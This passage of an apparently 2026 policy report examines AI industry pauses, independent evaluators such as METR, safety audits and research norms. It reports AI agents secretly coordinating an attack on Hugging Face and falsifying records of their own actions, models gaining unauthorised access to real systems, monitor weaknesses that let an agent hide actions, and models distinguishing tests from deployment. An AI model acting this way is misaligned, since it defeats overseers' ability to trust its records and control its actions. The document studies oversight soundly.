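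Government policy gave companies another reason to support the petition. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the two months before the petition appeared, the Trump administration had been restricting frontier models with few clear rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that faces sudden restrictions may well prefer an agreed international system, even if its leaders aren't afraid of extinction. These delays also show that a developer can hold back a model without changing its views.

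Competition with China mostly made a slowdown harder to achieve. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because China would not. The petition's signatories took account of this objection by asking for an international effort, but they had no way to get China to join.

### What the companies changed and what they gave up

At the end of July Axios wrote that momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point". Public statements changed the most. In June Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had explicitly called for a way to pause together. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all agreed that the pace should slow. But each wave of statements followed a new push, first from the attack and then from Coxon, so it isn't clear that statements were spreading on their own.

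Nobody measured whether employees' beliefs changed. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. That is a small number compared with the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn in July, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The report is therefore good evidence of serious disagreement, but not of how many people were on each side.

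OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs its models run inside the company and can stop them quickly. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, so the company would have had reason to do this even without a petition from employees.

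As for costly restraint, OpenAI took four steps that might count:

- It shut off the unreleased model involved in the attack. It had never planned to release that model, so it lost a research tool but no sales.
- Altman said that the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The pause covered only parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the attack.
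- In November it disclosed temporary stops in the training of some systems.
- It also disclosed that it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to its internal safety standards.

Anthropic delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. A spokesperson said the company might slow or hold back releases even when this was expensive.

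The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these examples, because a late release can send customers to a competitor. It shows that a frontier developer can accept that risk without waiting for its rivals to slow down. But both companies went on developing more powerful systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), and each delay was one company's response to a problem with its own models or security. If the industry had passed a tipping point for restraint, a developer without such a problem would have slowed down because others had, which did not happen in any of these cases.

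On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry agree on common limits and go beyond them only when developers could understand how their models behave. Altman welcomed the idea. Such an agreement could assure each company that the others will stop at the same point, provided that someone can check. Inc. Russia reported that the industry still had no binding agreement at the end of November.

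## Official reports and independent evaluators

Somebody would need to check that each company kept to a common limit on AI development, such as the one Pachocki proposed. Petitions and resignations show that insiders are worried, but they give rivals and governments little evidence to examine. Reports can supply more, whether their writers assess published research for governments or go inside a company to study its models and records.

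### Why engineers believe or dismiss a report

Suppose an engineer at Larch, the imaginary AI company, receives a report saying that models like Larch's could escape their developers' control. The engineer can't repeat the tests, so has to consider whether the people who ran them have done sound technical work before, whether they saw the models or only read about them, and who pays them. It also helps if they say how uncertain they are and print the objections of contributors who disagreed. Without those objections, the engineer can't tell whether everyone was convinced or some people gave way.

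People can accept weak evidence because they trust its source. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is best known for a graph of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR records how long each task takes people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR had already listed several differences between its tasks and real work, but people can share the graph without that list.

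A source that exaggerates can lose the trust of the engineers it most needs to reach. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests of whether models secretly act against their developers' wishes. The institute found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers closed off milder options one at a time until models blackmailed a fictional manager. Most news coverage did not explain this. Defenders replied that such tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances. But Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, a company whose practices the tests were supposed to influence, said that most papers of this kind lacked basic scientific rigour.

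### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asked for a regular scientific report on advanced AI. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the British government commissioned the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio is the chair. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) credit more than 100 experts, who together had full discretion over the content.

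The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, draws on existing research. Outside specialists comment on drafts of each part, as does an advisory panel to which 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member. The panel gives only technical feedback, so a government can object to a finding but can't remove it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two short updates came out between the full editions because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

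Both editions discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition found broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition judged that existing systems still lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release.

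The 2026 International AI Safety Report is better evidence of what specialists agree on than an open letter, because it also sets out where they disagree and the research behind each view. It is limited by its reliance on mainly public evidence, since the strongest models are inside companies. A sceptical executive might also discount the chair, Yoshua Bengio, because he signed the 2023 pause letter and later urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

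No frontier developer appears to have credited the report with a change in how it tests or releases models. The 2026 edition counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but many developers had promised such documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the first full edition existed. The report may have had unrecorded influence. It was also never likely to produce a clear example of a company changing its practices in response, because, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out, it makes no specific policy recommendations.

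### What the climate panel gains by being slow

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988, gives governments much more control. They agree on the outline of each report and nominate experts, from whom the panel's scientific leaders choose the authors. The authors must respond to every comment from several rounds of review. Delegates from the member governments must then agree on each line of the summary for policymakers. Authors attend to make sure any new wording still matches the science in the full report.

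Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss a summary that its own delegates accepted. The panel also gives its terms fixed meanings, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. But a cycle of reports takes five to seven years or more, and delegates can press for vaguer wording.

AI moves too fast for that timetable. A seven-year cycle that began in 2019, when GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, would have ended in 2026. Even the AI report's faster procedure leaves gaps. The 2025 edition was finished in early December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The 2026 edition came out five months before the Hugging Face attack.

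The AI report could use part of the climate panel's method without following its timetable. Governments might approve a two-page statement on loss of control each year and leave the rest to the scientists. However, their approval would do more to bind governments than to persuade engineers, who have little reason to care whether diplomats accepted the wording.

### An investigation inside OpenAI

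Evaluators who work inside a company can answer questions that published research can't. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. It found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how a test would be scored. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, which is a problem for any company that relies on such records to supervise its models.

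OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. After they pointed out gaps in their evidence, it supplied more records and invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They did not assess whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR has since argued that a full investigation should assess the fixes and trace the behaviour to its cause, such as training that rewarded it. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

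The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating over redactions. They stood by their main conclusions. Admitting this pressure makes them more believable, but the report's wording is probably gentler than it would have been without it.

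One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI, rather than the researchers, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States. If companies refused, the commenter thought the law should require this for incidents above a certain severity.

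### Reviews of a company's own safety claims

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages, and its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Outside readers have little chance of checking an argument that long, especially when some of the evidence is secret.

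In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

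A review can give AI developers information that a warning letter could not. Suppose a developer, Larch, says its model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, because training has made it well behaved, and because monitors would catch any misconduct. A reviewer accepts only the first reason. Larch can keep using the model, but it now knows that it has no accepted safety argument for a much stronger one, and that its claims about training and monitoring need work.

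Suppose a manager at Larch thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's monitoring is weak. Famous scientists would sign a letter about AI's dangers whether or not Larch's monitoring worked, so their letter leaves the estimate at 50%. A reviewer with access could either criticise or approve the monitoring, and would criticise 80% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. Criticism from the reviewer should therefore raise the manager's estimate to 89%, and approval should lower it to 18%.

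Such criticism can be specific. In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

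By November, METR was less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A related METR study estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

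That study seems to have changed beliefs. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner, although people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months. METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, which made the result harder to dismiss as the work of people looking for bad news. But most of the readers who changed their minds already followed METR closely.

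### What companies changed after outsiders looked

Evaluators have a better record of changing routine practice than the international report does. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, gathering transcripts for METR led Anthropic's staff to notice a set that the search had missed, and they found a fourth incident in it. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

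One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they did not verify this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

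Each company had its own reasons to make these repairs. None of METR's reviews of Anthropic concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, so nobody yet knows whether a frontier developer would give up a profitable release because an evaluator objected.

### Grades and league tables

Public rankings put a different kind of pressure on companies, because customers, recruits and journalists can compare grades without reading a report. Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute, which organised most of the open letters, has asked a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In the first round, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*.

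The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies. Anthropic led with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were worst for "existential safety", the area closest to catastrophic risk, where no company got more than a D+ and six got an F.

The rankings' effect on companies' conduct is unclear. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, the companies at the top weakened or dropped commitments over the same years. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all previously committed to pause development under certain conditions. Because a ranking only compares companies with each other, a company can stay first while the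 whole field gets worse.

A company can also raise its grade by publishing more, without making any model safer. Information sharing is one of the six areas the index covers. If the areas count equally, raising that grade from D to B+ adds about 0.38 points to the overall score, which equals the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) in July. Greater openness is useful in itself, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves.

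To test whether rankings work, the organisers could tell a random half of the companies their grades six months before publication, along with the three cheapest ways to improve. With only nine companies, the result would be weak evidence, but better than comparing the companies' ranks.

### Who controls the evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help a criminal, and details of training methods or computing power could help a competitor. Secrecy about training may also improve safety if it stops rivals from speeding up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that companies should show the evidence to trusted outsiders, who then publish their conclusions and reasoning.

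However, the facts needed to judge the risk are often also valuable to competitors. METR could not publish some of the findings that mattered most to the conclusions of its November study, because Anthropic had redacted them. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the findings were proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One sceptic replied that the report was "missing too much". Although METR had spent 11 weeks inside the company, readers had to take the study's central claim largely on trust.

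Terms have varied a great deal from one review to the next.

| Review in 2026 | What evaluators saw | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days on site | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could say whether important information was missing |
| Monitoring system (OpenAI) | Internal code, documents and some staff | Evaluators published a summary of a 61-page report and could not disclose redactions |
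| Misalignment, October (Anthropic) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but removed nothing |
| Automated research, November (Anthropic) | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |

In September, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

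Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings and can demand only narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Newer evaluators start with less access and need permission to publish. A trial period is reasonable when an unfamiliar evaluator asks to see trade secrets, but it also lets the company decide which evaluators get better terms.

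A developer that chooses which reviews to publish can mislead readers even if every review is honest. Suppose a developer called Larch has an unsafe model and can show it privately to five evaluators, each with a 20% chance of missing the problem. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will approve the model. Larch could publish that review and use its contracts to keep the others secret. Readers would see one honest review by a competent evaluator and not know that four others might have disagreed.

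Funding can make an evaluator dependent even when it doesn't come from the company being evaluated. METR accepts no payment from AI developers, but in September the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that its philanthropic funding leads back to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check the allegations, and Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May and October is evidence against the idea that it exists to flatter the company. Still, suspicious readers would find it easier to trust an evaluator with several unconnected funders.

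### What the new auditors would need

The White House Accord calls for outside auditors without settling how they should work. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for full independence, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Control instead of safety*.

Bank examiners work for public authorities, and a bank can't dismiss them. AI auditors could get some of that protection from a multi-year contract that a company can end only by publicly giving its reasons. Companies should also have to announce every audit when it begins, so that they can't hide the unfavourable ones. When evidence is redacted, a second evaluator or a government institute could read the full version and say whether it supports the published conclusion.

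Auditors also need to hear from staff. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews, since an engineer is unlikely to describe a failed safety test in front of a manager. These interviews matter more now that OpenAI has dismissed the researcher who was METR's technical contact.

Even with better access, evaluators would still have to work out what to audit. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's figures against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to prove false.

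Some safety claims can already be audited. "Our model is well aligned" is too vague to check, but Larch could claim that its monitors miss fewer than 5% of serious violations. An auditor could test this by secretly planting 100 violations of the relevant kinds. If the monitors caught them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that they miss less than about 3% of violations like those. The result would be much weaker evidence of how well the monitors work on a model that can recognise a planted violation or invent a kind of misconduct the auditor never thought of.

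An auditor trusted by several companies could also tell Larch that its rival Alder really had slowed down, without revealing Alder's secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step in this direction, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same assessment. But one measure under discussion in October would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but prevent any single evaluator from comparing the two companies firsthand. Separate teams could still compare them if they used the same tests and had the right to share their results.

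## Rules and habits of AI research communities

Auditors need a standard to compare companies against. AI researchers and companies have been writing standards for themselves since about 2019, in conference rules, documents that accompany new models, and published safety policies.

A research community's norms can change behaviour without changing anyone's mind. People act on a persuasive report because they believe it, but they may follow a norm only because colleagues, reviewers or an employer expect it. An engineer at Larch, the imaginary AI company, might consider a safety test useless and still run it, because the whole team does and a manager would ask about a missing result. The team could keep running the test after the people who first argued for it had left. But an engineer who sees no point in the test will probably do the least that the manager will accept.

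Some norms spread by example, as when one company publishes a safety document, recruits and journalists praise it, and its rivals publish their own. Other norms are enforced by gatekeepers, such as journals, conferences, funders or insurers, which can refuse people something they need. Either way, people can come to follow the norm without thinking about it, which Finnemore and Sikkink called internalisation.

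### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began to require a statement in every paper about the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed when authors thought the question did not apply. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half less than one.

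Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Some researchers left out harms altogether, and one group wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described benefits at length and ended with a sentence of caution. The most common subjects were efficiency (30%), bias (24%), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). Catastrophic risk is not among the 11 types of impact the paper lists. The requirement seems to have prompted researchers to write about problems their field already discussed.

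A few authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words long and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors had to state, among other things, whether they had discussed possible harms to society. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of social impact in only 32.9% of that year's papers. In a sample of 231 of these discussions, 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm and 2% described steps the authors had taken to do so. One year of compulsory statements had not created a habit, although the comparison with the previous year is a little unfair because these discussions now counted towards the page limit.

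### Ethics review and the rules in 2026

NeurIPS also started to send some papers to ethics reviewers. In 2020 it forwarded 13, rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). In 2021 technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the main conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, who helped run the conference, wrote in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that they wanted to prompt reflection and not to police anyone.

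Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. Two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but they still disagreed on most of the papers that either one flagged.

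Reviewers flagged 4.37% of papers in 2022 and 3.77% in 2023. This fall is weak evidence for the view in NeurIPS (2023) that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. In 2022, reviewers in the main part of the conference flagged 80 papers without naming a concern, and in 2023 they had to name one. Without those 80 papers, the rate in the main part rose from 2.7% to 3.2%.

NeurIPS still requires the checklist. According to the copy printed in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI exercise coaching, the organisers reject any submission that lacks a checklist without review, but answering "no" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection. The 2026 code of ethics bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. NeurIPS reserves the right to reject work that violates the code, but says it rarely does so (NeurIPS, 2026).

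ICML, another leading machine learning conference, still required an impact statement in 2026, but it gave authors a sentence they could copy, which says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

Conferences on language research have had more success with a narrower demand, that authors include a section on the limitations of their own work. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues found in *What Limits Us?* (2026) that fewer than 10% of papers had such a section when it was voluntary. At the first conference to require one, in late 2022, 97.8% did, and by late 2025 every paper did. The content also improved somewhat, from fewer than two kinds of limitation per section in 2020 to about three in 2025. But authors still soften what they admit. In 90 papers from 2025, the section stated no limitation outright, and some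 of these sections only suggested future work. The conferences have since gone further by publishing authors' completed checklists with their papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

### How medical journals got trials registered

Medical editors used a stronger version of the same power. Companies and researchers often left disappointing clinical trials unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were. A public register would show which trials were missing from the literature, and people had debated such measures in medical journals for more than 30 years, according to *The ICMJE and URM*. In September 2004, a committee of editors from leading journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. If enrolment began after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register the trial before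 enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

Deborah Zarin and colleagues at ClinicalTrials.gov, then the largest register, found that it grew 73% in five months, from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October. Some of that increase was a backlog of older trials. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations on a Japanese register also peaked around September 2005, but then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. ClinicalTrials.gov kept growing and held more than 40,000 trials by April 2007.

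The editors succeeded where argument had failed because they made registration a condition of publication. *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) reports that drug companies and researchers at first resisted the policy, fearing extra work and a loss of competition. Suppose registering a trial costs a company $20,000 in staff time and lost secrecy, and a paper in a leading journal is worth $500,000 to it. Before the rule, the company would simply lose $20,000 by registering. After it, any company with more than a 4% chance of getting into such a journal did better by registering, whatever it thought of the policy. The journals also acted together, so an author could not avoid the rule by submitting to another leading journal. Editors could check compliance by looking up a trial's registration number.

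Many researchers still registered their clinical trials late. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a review in which the share of trials registered on time was only 3% in 2009 and 21% in 2013. Later studies found shares of 58.6% in rheumatology and 69% in Switzerland. A researcher who registers after seeing some results can choose the measure that makes the treatment look best. Even proper registration did not always prevent this. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked 147 adequately registered trials and found discrepancies between the registered and published outcomes in 31% of them.

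AI conferences could copy the editors by jointly refusing papers on powerful new models unless their authors had registered the safety tests in advance and reported all the results. Researchers who need publications would probably comply within a year, but the companies that build the most capable models need them much less.

### Frontier research leaves the conferences

A conference can set rules only for the papers submitted to it. OpenAI submitted its GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS in 2020, so it had to write about the model's effects on society. It announced GPT-4 in March 2023 in a report it published itself, and left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. If conferences refused a frontier developer's papers, the company would lose some prestige and perhaps some recruits, but it could still release its models.

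Academic rules may still influence companies indirectly, since many of their future employees publish at conferences as students and could bring their habits with them. Unlike conferences, universities and funders can act before the research starts. In 2020 Stanford researchers developed a review process that makes ethical reflection a condition of funding, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024). Funders have also restricted some dangerous work in biology. Frontier developers, however, get their money from investors and customers.

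### GPT-2 and the habit of holding back

Without a gatekeeper, frontier developers have mostly set norms by example. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI instead published four versions of increasing size over nine months while outside researchers studied the risks. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest had about 1.5 billion.

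One group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another found that readers gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the next largest's 6.72, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not detect every threat.

Some researchers called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full version of GPT-2 a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model at Brown University, argued that withholding it mainly slowed work on detecting fake text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay did little good because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might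 set a useful precedent.

A few others did follow the precedent. The Allen Institute for AI released a similar model in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later of ControlAI, had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. These examples come from OpenAI's own report, and the restraint required little sacrifice because GPT-2 was not a product. The norm was also easy to break. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer online access to its image generator before publishing the model, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

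Only the profitable part of the habit lasted. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it. This lets a company cut off dangerous users, but it also protects revenue, so the practice is weak evidence of how worried the company is.

### System cards

OpenAI published a model card with the last version of GPT-2. Model cards, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had recently proposed, are short documents that describe a model's intended uses and weaknesses. OpenAI published longer "system cards" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic also began publishing system cards, and the cards grew to include tests for biological misuse, deception and other dangers.

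By 2025 AI developers were criticising one another for releasing models without a model card or system card. When xAI released Grok 4 without one that July, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained in public, and xAI published a model card the next month. The criticism may have prompted this, although xAI could have been planning to publish one anyway. But companies still decide for themselves when to follow the norm. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its model card, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

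### The spread of frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and control severe dangers in its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It required the company to stop if a model reached a certain level of danger without matching safeguards in place. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris.

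As with the medical journals, the deadline prompted action. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their safety frameworks in the ten days before the Paris summit opened in February 2025. By November, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Safety frameworks have changed some routine practices. Anthropic's framework had described the kind of case in which a model might help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 the company could not rule out this risk for Claude Opus 4, so it applied stricter safeguards and released the model. The framework therefore did not require Anthropic to give up a product.

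These documents concentrate on the same few dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and they share some gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored 12 of the documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic again scored highest, at 34%, but the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

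Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If a developer called Larch adopts such a rule and its rival Alder releases a dangerous model, the rule allows Larch to release one that is just as dangerous, because a second such model adds little to the existing risk. Alder can then use Larch's model to justify its next release. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

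Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. This is the problem of mutual assurance that Larch and Alder faced in the higher-risk game. A company can use a framework to tell rivals what it intends to do, but it can rewrite the framework as soon as the promise becomes hard to keep.

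### Promises compared with conduct

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight earlier commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, nearly all of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13% and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run the model), the average was only 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

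A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company with a zero may still guard its models well without disclosing how, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models at all. A high score doesn't show that a company's promises changed what it did, since it might have done the same things without them. SaferAI rates only the content of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them. Someone with inside access has to check that, as METR has begun to do.

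### The paperwork objection

Critics can point to plenty of evidence so far. Authors can satisfy ICML's requirement by pasting in a ready-made sentence, researchers register trials after starting them, and AI companies publish policies that leave the important decisions open. These documents may even do harm if they give a company an undeserved reputation for safety or lead officials to believe the problem is under control.

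Defenders reply that a written promise gives outsiders something to check. Wang and colleagues could score the companies only because those companies had made public commitments, and critics could show that Anthropic had weakened its framework by comparing the new version with the old one. Mathieu and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to catch medical researchers changing their outcomes. This reply is convincing for precise promises but not for vague ones, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise that it "may consider" a pause.

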